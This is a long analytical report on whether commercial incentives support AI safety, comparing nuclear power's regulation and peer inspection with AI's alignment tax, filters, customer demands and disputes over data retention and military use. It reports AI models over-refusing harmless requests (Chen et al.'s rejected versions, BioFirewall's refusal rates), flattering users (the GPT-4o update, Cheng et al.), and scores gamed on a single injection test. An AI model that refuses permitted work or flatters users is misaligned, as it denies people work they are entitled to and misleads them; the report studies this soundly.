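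The typical transfer took place around 2001. Hausman found that after transfers there were fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers received less radiation. Such incidents are rare, so her estimates are imprecise. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, stated more cautiously that safety had not deteriorated and had improved in some cases.

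Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the size of the improvement. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute casts some doubt on the claim that competition made reactors safer, but Lei and Tsai did not find that it made them more dangerous.

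Hausman's explanation is that unsafe reactors are also unprofitable. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and its owner earns $30 per megawatt-hour above running costs. The owner then loses $720,000 for each day the reactor is out of service, or almost $22 million in a 30-day shutdown. A regulated utility stood to lose less because it could pass many of its costs on to customers. The NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, which summarises research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, reports that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points with deregulation and consolidation, mainly because reactors spent fewer days out of service.

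But owners have to fear long shutdowns partly because the NRC can order them. Hausman stresses that her result might not hold under weaker safety rules. She adds that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly, that limited liability gives companies too little reason to prevent one, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. The last warning is consistent with Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents.

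An AI developer also loses money when its service stops working, so it has a similar reason to care about reliability. But it can keep earning money from a model that helps somebody commit fraud. For third-party safety, the profit motive would work as it did in Hausman's study only if somebody could make the developer withdraw a dangerous model.

### Safe reactors that became too expensive to build

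Nuclear companies made their reactors safer, but few could build new ones at a price customers would pay. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that orders for new American reactors ended in 1979. Orders had been falling since the mid-1970s, when electricity demand began to grow more slowly, so the Three Mile Island accident was not the only cause. New subsidies in 2005 led companies to start building four reactors, but they abandoned two during construction.

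People disagree about how much of the cost comes from safety rules. AIER blames regulators for overruns and delays, but it also blames subsidies for encouraging companies in the 1960s to build too many different designs and to make them larger too quickly. The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* reports, using industry data, that existing plants' spending on equipment and other investments to meet regulations rose from $629 million in 2006 to $2 billion in 2015, or from $9.6 million to $32.7 million per plant. The figures don't show whether the added protection was worth the money.

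International comparisons suggest that rising costs are not inevitable. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that the figures left out interest paid during construction, which can be very large when a project runs late, and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends. Even if the reported trends are right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety rules, because countries also differed in how often they changed designs and how experienced their builders were.

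In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why American plants became more expensive to build. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision of the work, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety requirements contributed, but so did falling productivity on building sites and late design changes. These causes are hard to separate, because a new safety rule can force builders to change a half-finished plant.

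There is also evidence that slow licensing made reactors somewhat safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose operating licence reviews took longer later reported fewer safety incidents. The pattern held after controlling for many other differences between reactors, though unmeasured differences may remain.

As with air travel, spending too much on safety can lead to deaths. An online *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear power, opens with a remark by David Okrent, a former adviser on reactor safety, that people who don't pursue safety cost-effectively are killing people. If expensive rules stop a utility from building a reactor, it may burn coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people even without an accident. Similarly, if safeguards made careful AI developers' products too expensive, some customers might choose a cheaper model with fewer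 protections.

The American government has recently tried to make nuclear regulation faster and cheaper. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which instructed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. The NRC gets nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026) proposed fixed caps on some of these fees to carry out the order, and the agency issued a final fee rule in June 2026. Caps make the cost of a review more predictable for applicants, but they could also discourage the NRC from spending extra time on a difficult case, since it could no longer charge the applicant for that time. It is too early to know how these changes will affect accidents.

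### Would AI developers suffer from a rival's accident?

INPO worked because utilities expected to suffer from one another's accidents and had little to gain from them. Most utilities were local monopolies in 1979, so customers couldn't respond to Three Mile Island by switching to a more careful one. AI customers can often switch to a rival after an accident.

Suppose four AI developers have 100 customers each and one of them causes a serious accident. A tenth of all customers stop using AI, leaving each developer with 90. The developer responsible then loses half of its remaining customers to its three rivals, which gain 15 each and end up with 105, more than before the accident. If a fifth of all customers had stopped using AI instead, each rival would have ended up with about 93. With these invented numbers, the rivals lose customers overall only if the accident makes more than about 14%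 of all customers stop using AI.

A small accident at one AI developer may therefore help its rivals, while a disaster could hurt every developer. Even then, businesses that have come to depend on AI might keep using it. Governments seem more likely than customers to judge developers as a group, and may respond to one company's accident by restricting the whole industry. Fear of such a response was also one of the main reasons the nuclear utilities began working together.

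### Could direct rivals inspect one another?

The oil industry has already faced this problem. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that oil companies had good reason to create their own INPO, since one company's spill could threaten them all, and that they could easily afford it. But they used more varied technology than nuclear operators, and they worried that inspectors from rival companies would see their trade secrets. They also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to claims under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that regulated utilities had less to fear from antitrust law.

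All these obstacles apply to AI. Trade secrets are a bigger problem than at nuclear plants, because a visiting engineer could use what they learned about a rival's training methods to win that rival's customers. INPO inspectors judge plants against practices that operators have refined over decades, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous behaviour. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models.

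Peer inspection in nuclear power continued after half of the reactors moved into competitive electricity markets, and their owners stayed in INPO. This is encouraging, but these companies all sell the same electricity, and a better safety procedure gives its owner little commercial advantage to protect from rivals.

An inspection body for AI could reduce the risk to trade secrets by employing its own staff instead of borrowing them from rivals. It could begin with the organisational matters that an airline-style licence would cover, which reveal little about how a model works. Matching industry salaries would be important, as it is at INPO, because inspectors need to know as much as the people they inspect. With so few frontier developers, it would be easier to get every chief executive into one room, but a body limited to American companies would leave out their foreign competitors.

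It would also need to be independent of the industry's lobbyists. The oil companies founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying organisation. INPO is also formally exposed to industry influence, since utility executives sit on its board, but Rees found that the board rarely overruled the staff. In a presentation published by CISAC at Stanford University, INPO's former president James Ellis lists independence from the board, the members and the regulator among the reasons INPO works.

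### Nuclear models for AI

Several proposals for AI borrow parts of this system. The jointly owned insurer that one expert suggested in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* would be close to NEIL and INPO combined. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and should have to insure against that liability. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and insurers would have a reason to monitor the developers.

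In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different arrangement, in which governments license private regulators and AI companies must choose one of them. Rivals would not need to inspect one another, but a private regulator might attract customers by being lenient, so the government would have to watch the regulators closely.

Four frontier developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took a more modest step in 2023 when they founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. Sharing advice is much easier than accepting a bad grade from competitors. INPO both shares advice and gives grades that have consequences.

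Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers that document their safety decisions thoroughly, and that certified developers receive a cap on their liability. Careful companies might welcome the cap because it would make their potential losses more predictable. But it could leave the victims of a large disaster dependent on Congress, as Price-Anderson does. A developer that expected never to pay damages would also have little reason to apply. Utilities could not choose whether to apply, because they needed a licence to run a reactor.

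## Whether safety measures make AI models less capable

Safety requirements helped make nuclear reactors expensive, and sceptics of the commercial argument for AI safety fear that safeguards will make a careful developer's model less capable than its rivals'. Measurements of this loss of capability, known as the alignment tax, range from almost half of a model's reasoning accuracy to no detectable loss, depending a lot on how the developer makes the model safe.

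### What safeguards can cost

Safety training can damage skills that the model already had. The usual way to measure this is to test the model before and after the training:

alignment tax = score before − score after

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's test score after safety training. One of its models scored 64.3 on a test of following instructions before the training and 51.9 afterwards, a tax of 12.4 points. Safety training may also improve a score, in which case *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before answering, counts the tax as zero. The result depends on which skills researchers test, because a model can keep its general knowledge and still become worse at following instructions.

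A model may also keep its skills but refuse to use them. Researchers measure this by sending it harmless requests and counting the refusals. Ordinary benchmarks can fail to distinguish refusal from inability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that do computer security work, counts refusals on one of its benchmarks as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses the other 20. Its score is 60%, although it solved 75% of the tasks it attempted. The 60% matters to a customer who needs the work done, but judging whether safety training made the model less skilled requires both figures. Even the 75% may overstate its skill if it refused the hardest tasks.

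Some safeguards need extra computation, for example when a second model checks every request and reply. Developers can measure this fairly easily as a percentage of the cost of running the main model. Delay is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody can observe when a company would have released its model without the safety work.

### The first measurements

In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first studies of whether safety measures make language models less capable. They gave models of different sizes a prompt containing example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made smaller models do worse on some tests, but the largest lost little or nothing. This suggested that the loss in capability might shrink as models grew.

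In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early result. They had people compare a model's answers, then trained the model to produce the kind people preferred. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training. But the training lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original training material reduced these declines.

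Later researchers found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Several techniques reduced the damage, but a slight loss remained.

"Tax" is a slightly misleading word for what Ouyang and his co-authors found. The training lowered their model's scores on some benchmarks but made it a much better product, so a company would have wanted to train it this way even with no interest in safety. Refusals that protect third parties don't offer developers the same commercial benefit, so developers have more reason to worry about any loss of capability they cause.

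### Safety training and reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to reason and then trains it to refuse harmful requests. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that anyone can download, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals followed a short, fixed passage of reasoning in one set of examples and long reasoning in the other. They then tested the model on difficult mathematics and science problems, and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

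| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more accuracy than it had gained from learning to reason. The model may have learned to cut its reasoning short on ordinary problems too. Training on long refusals reduced accuracy less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

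Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models and measured their accuracy on graduate-level science questions. With short refusals, each model's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. With long refusals, one model's accuracy fell by only 1 point, though its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The other model's accuracy fell by 8 points, and it became no safer.

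These numbers probably exaggerate what a commercial developer would lose. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as simplified, and it ended with five passes through a set of examples that were all refusals. A company planning to sell the model would normally mix in other material and keep testing the model's skills. All three models came from the same base model. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means three more wrong answers. Still, the experiment shows that careless safety training can ruin a product, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to do less safety training.

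### Cheaper ways to train a safe model

Better training methods can avoid most of this damage, at least in small models. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Before safety training, the model solved 82% of a set of school mathematics problems and gave harmful answers to 14% of the requests in a standard safety test. An existing method reduced harmful answers to 0.5%, but the model then solved only 58% of the mathematics problems. The paper's new method also reduced harmful answers to 0.5%, and the model still solved 82% of the problems.

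Both Niu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues start from the idea that safety training does harm when it changes parts of the model that support other skills. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Sun and colleagues handle each step like this:

1. They use a small sample of ordinary tasks to find the directions in which a change would affect the model's general skills.
2. They calculate the change that would make the model safer.
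3. They remove the part of that change that points in any of the directions they want to protect.
4. They apply what is left, and update the protected directions from time to time as the model changes.

In symbols, if g is the proposed safety step and the columns of U are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new step is

g − U(Uᵀg)

If a model had only two parameters, and changing the first would damage its general skills, a proposed safety step of (3, 4) would be restricted to (0, 4). The model would still become safer, but each step would achieve less than it would without the restriction.

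Results varied with the model. When Sun and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B through two rounds of ordinary safety training, its score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 51.9. With their method, the score was 64.0, and the model also did slightly better on a test of refusing harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 to 43.3 under ordinary training and reached only 57.7 with the method, recovering about 60% of the loss. It was also less safe with the method, scoring 94.5 instead of 99.9 on the refusal test. Both methods protect only the skills that researchers think to include in their sample, and neither paper tested models close to the size of the best commercial ones.

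Avoiding the tax in this way takes extra training time. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, their method took 2 hours 56 minutes, and the older remedy of mixing in a large amount of general material took more than four hours. The extra training is a one-off expense, which a developer can spread over every customer who uses the model.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, including better examples for safety training and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of reasoning about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that meet automatically checkable conditions.

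This research lends some support to Tsoy's assumption that extra safety data never makes a model less useful, and Tsoy cites both methods as ways to achieve this in practice. But the assumption applies only after a firm has chosen its preferred balance between safety and usefulness, with more data helping the model to reach it. Choosing that balance may still involve giving up some of one for the other.

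### Refusing too much

The easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more often, and a test of mathematics or general knowledge may not detect the extra refusals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how tempting this approach is. In the study, AI agents worked as researchers. They devised training methods, tried them and built on the ones that worked.

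Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and help with dangerous activities, in a model with 32 billion parameters. They scored each new version by how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour it closed. They rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original did.

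The best accepted version scored 21.6, roughly what a model would get for closing about a fifth of the gap on all ten problems. The best rejected version scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had become too quick to refuse, and every version that scored between 21.6 and 48.0 failed for this reason. The main conflict was between safety and willingness to help. The different kinds of safety rarely conflicted with one another, and about a third of all versions improved on all ten problems at once.

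Chen and colleagues set a strict limit, though. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 means refusing something obviously harmless, the original model averaged 1.01 and the rejected version with the highest safety score averaged 1.87. A developer might reasonably accept that increase for more than twice the safety improvement, especially in a product for the general public. Other versions refused far more. In a separate experiment, where agents could succeed by improving on a single safety test, some models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

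The versions that passed may also have lost some capability. Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and in their main experiments they rejected a model only if its whole margin of error lay below that of the original. This check could miss a small but real loss, or a larger one in a skill they did not test.

### Filters and the people they block

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a filter around it. Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, are separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's replies and block material on subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a version suitable for everyday use raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In January 2026 it described a newer system with a refusal rate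 of 0.05%, which needed about one fortieth as much computation as a simpler design used for comparison. On a service with a million requests a day, the older system would add about 3,800 refusals and the newer one would make about 500.

Averages like these don't show which users are refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on the system, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in a much harder, graduate-level one. A chemist could therefore find Claude frustrating to use while most customers never noticed the filter. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, but they need more computation, so the developer can either pay for that or leave its expert customers with more refusals.

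Biologists have a similar problem. In *BioFirewall* (2026), commercial models had to screen biological sequences, some of them for toxins and others harmless. The three Claude models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet but far fewer harmless sequences, so Sonnet was only slightly more cautious and much less useful. Even the Opus rate could be a nuisance. If a laboratory submitted 1,000 harmless sequences and 10 toxins, Opus would refuse about 66 harmless sequences and 8 toxins at these rates, so almost nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model recognised a danger, because the model may only be avoiding the subject.

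### Selling one model with different safeguards

The three Claude models differ in many ways besides their safeguards, so comparing them can't establish exactly how much the safeguards reduce capability. A cleaner test is to compare two versions of the same model when a developer offers one with tighter restrictions to the public and one with looser restrictions to customers it has vetted. If the versions are otherwise identical, any difference in their results must come from the restrictions.

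Such a comparison has to separate the abilities a safeguard is meant to remove from those it removes by accident. If the public version scores 30 points lower on a test of breaking into computers, most of that drop is intended, and it would be odd to count it as a side effect. Scores on related work, such as finding weaknesses in a company's own software at its request, would better measure the unwanted loss. If the public version refuses this work too, it loses legitimate business. If the two versions do equally well on everything else, most customers lose nothing from the restriction.

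The comparison also leaves out any lost capability or delay that both versions share. Both may have gone through the same safety training and waited for the same tests, so a small gap between them would not prove that safety measures had little effect. Restricted access can also limit customers more than benchmark scores indicate. A security firm that fails the developer's vetting cannot use the capability at all, even though the model still has it.

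### How long safety work takes

Safety training itself can be quick. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on short refusals took 10 minutes on eight powerful processors, and training on long ones took about 15. It takes much longer to find a method that works and check that it has not broken anything else.

AI may speed up safety training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create safety training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for an earlier chat model. But the early version of Opus had already had some safety training, and the audit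 covered only those ten problems.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. Running one AI agent cost about $4 an hour, and a team of five agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human proposal. The comparison was not quite fair because only the agents could test and revise their ideas.

If automated research works as well in practice as it did in these experiments, a careful developer could release its models sooner. But it may not save time on the most serious risks. Chen and colleagues studied failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and training with each method took about half an hour in their main experiments. They warn that harder problems might appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and that researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. Better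 training methods also can't replace the extra time that provides most of the protection in Gan's model of the race between laboratories.

### When a safety score measures capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety scores improve as models become more capable. If safety scores did so automatically, developers would have little need to worry that safety measures make models less capable, but the paper argued that this pattern is a reason to distrust the scores. It uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

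The researchers first collected the results of dozens of language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined these results into one capability score for each model, using a statistical technique that finds the main way the models differ. For the chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. Finally, they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on tests that the field treats as measures of safety.

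Two tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%, so one of the alignment tests tracked capability more closely than capability tests usually track each other. A developer could raise its score on that test just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as a safety achievement.

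This helps explain why companies can sincerely say that safety and commercial success go together. People prefer competent answers, so a test based on their preferences will mostly reward competence, which companies already want to improve. The result is much weaker evidence about protecting strangers from misuse. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable model may have fewer random accidents and still do more harm when someone misuses it.

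Later work supports this distinction. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training raised accuracy by 23 percentage points and made harmful answers more than three times as common. Before safety training, their three reasoning models ranked in the same order for accuracy and harmfulness. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but these did not learn to refuse dangerous requests merely by becoming more capable.

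Chen and colleagues found a different reason to distrust safety scores. Their agents tried to improve a model's score on a single test of whether it obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, and the best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other tests of the same problem, that method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. A customer comparing products by a single published safety score could easily pay extra for a model that had improved on one test without becoming safer in general.

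### Systems designed for safety from the start

Developers add most safeguards to models they built mainly to be capable. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to try a different approach. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true.

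For a buyer, the obvious drawback is that such a system would not act on its own. It could estimate whether a fix to a computer program would work, but a company that wanted an agent to make the fix would need a different system. That could matter more than any of the losses above, because so much of the commercial interest in AI is now in agents. It might matter less for scientific research, where customers often want a good explanation with an honest estimate of its uncertainty.

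A 2025 paper by Bengio and others sets out the design and argues for it, but does not test a working system against commercial models, so it gives no basis for estimating how much capability, if any, the design loses. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same questions and similar computing power, and measure how accurate their stated probabilities were as well as how many questions they answered.

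The proposal would also allow customers to keep using agents. Scientist AI could check each action that an ordinary agent proposes and block it if the estimated chance of harm was too high. Like Anthropic's classifiers, these checks would require extra computation and block some harmless actions.

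## What buyers of AI ask for

Customers might accept a slower or more hesitant model if they valued the protection its safeguards provide. The commercial argument assumes that customers value this protection and can tell a safer model from a less safe one. Surveys are some help in checking these assumptions, but two disputes in 2026 in which customers objected to a safeguard are more informative.

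### What businesses tell surveys

Most surveys of business buyers come from firms with something to sell, and few compare safety with price. One that does is a 2024 survey of 600 American IT decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Security and safety was the most common reason they gave for moving to a new language model, at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and additional capabilities (41%). The margin of error in a survey of this size is about 4 percentage points, so the four reasons were practically tied. The top answer also combined safety of any kind with security, which mostly protects the customer's own data and systems.

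In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly a third of respondents whose organisations used AI reported negative consequences from its inaccuracy.

Buyers also need AI to stay available. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* describes a 2026 poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. The poll found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, and 27% of the executives said they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations. Zapier has a commercial interest in this worry, because its software connects to many suppliers. But customers did lose access in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its best models and could comply in time only by switching those models off for everyone.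 An executive at Avantra, another automation company, said that customers who had planned for such a loss barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble.

A buyer this dependent may have mixed feelings about a developer willing to withdraw a dangerous model. The withdrawal might protect the public, but the buyer would lose a service it needs and might choose a less scrupulous supplier next time.

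### The dispute over stored data

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days when business customers used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It wanted to catch misuse, especially new kinds of cyberattack. An attacker may spread an attack across many requests that each look harmless. To detect this, a developer may have to compare activity across several sessions, users and accounts, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

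Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data. It still predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule.

The prediction was right. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" (*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, 2026). Some executives feared that their trade secrets would reach competitors, or that AI companies would use what they learned to build competing products. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir gave businesses similar warnings, though both companies sell AI products of their own.

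OpenAI used the opportunity in August to remind customers that it offers eligible ones zero data retention, meaning it keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. But in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged the problem Anthropic was trying to solve. Some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and OpenAI's existing checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately. It therefore previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns of misuse and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

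Anthropic gave way on 1 September, announcing a replacement developed with more than 100 customers. It planned to release an early version on 23 November. Customers still have to keep 30 days of prompts and replies, but they can store them with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic receives an alert but can't see the data. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had told Anthropic that only their own staff should review such material.

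These customers did demand a kind of safety, control over their own data, but it conflicted with a safeguard for people an attacker might target. The compromise keeps the monitoring but probably weakens it. The customer reviews the evidence, and may have reasons to keep quiet if the attacker works for it. Anthropic also can't compare flagged conversations across customers to find out whether one attacker is behind several incidents.

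Both sides of the debate about competition can find support in this dispute. Anthropic adopted an unpopular safeguard, a rival used it to attract customers, and Anthropic retreated in less than three months, as sceptics would predict. But both companies also ended up building monitoring that customers might accept. OpenAI requires customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing to set up storage they control, which resembles Anthropic's solution.

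It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists the rule among several possible reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Others were customers' dislike of some of its models and an impressive new model from OpenAI.

### Users who prefer flattery

A business usually notices when a model's mistakes cost it money, but someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice may never find out that the advice was bad.

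Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

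Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified. The table gives the average ratings of people who got the flattering AI, relative to those who got the other one:

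| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more, and they called it objective about as often as the other group called their AI objective. They preferred the less safe product and apparently did not recognise what was wrong with it, so both assumptions about customers failed. Some of the harm also fell on people who are not the AI company's customers, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

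The second experiment may exaggerate the preference for flattery. The alternative was a chatbot told to treat the participant's behaviour as morally unacceptable, which few people would enjoy. A frank but sympathetic chatbot might have done better. Participants in both experiments estimated how likely they were to use the AI again, but nobody checked whether they did. Cheng and colleagues think people might change their minds if they realised a chatbot was flattering them.

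OpenAI had already discovered that pleasing users can make a model worse. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI later explained that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. According to an opinion article in Observer, the updated model told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices that they were "speaking their truth". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had damaged people's trust.

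Users can therefore turn against flattery when it is blatant enough. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI soon restored the old one for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The protesters were not asking for the withdrawn April update, and some just preferred GPT-4o's writing or had grown used to it. Still, users won't necessarily welcome a change that makes a chatbot less eager to please. OpenAI has since let users choose among several personalities and adjusted the default tone again after complaints that it was too formal.

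### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The US Department of Defense objected to safeguards much more openly. It began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July. That September, it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department refused to let a private supplier set any limits.

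When negotiations failed, the government did more than switch suppliers. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The government issued formal notices under two laws in March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

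Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. Her ruling therefore does not oblige the department to accept Anthropic's restrictions.

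An appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, upholding the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

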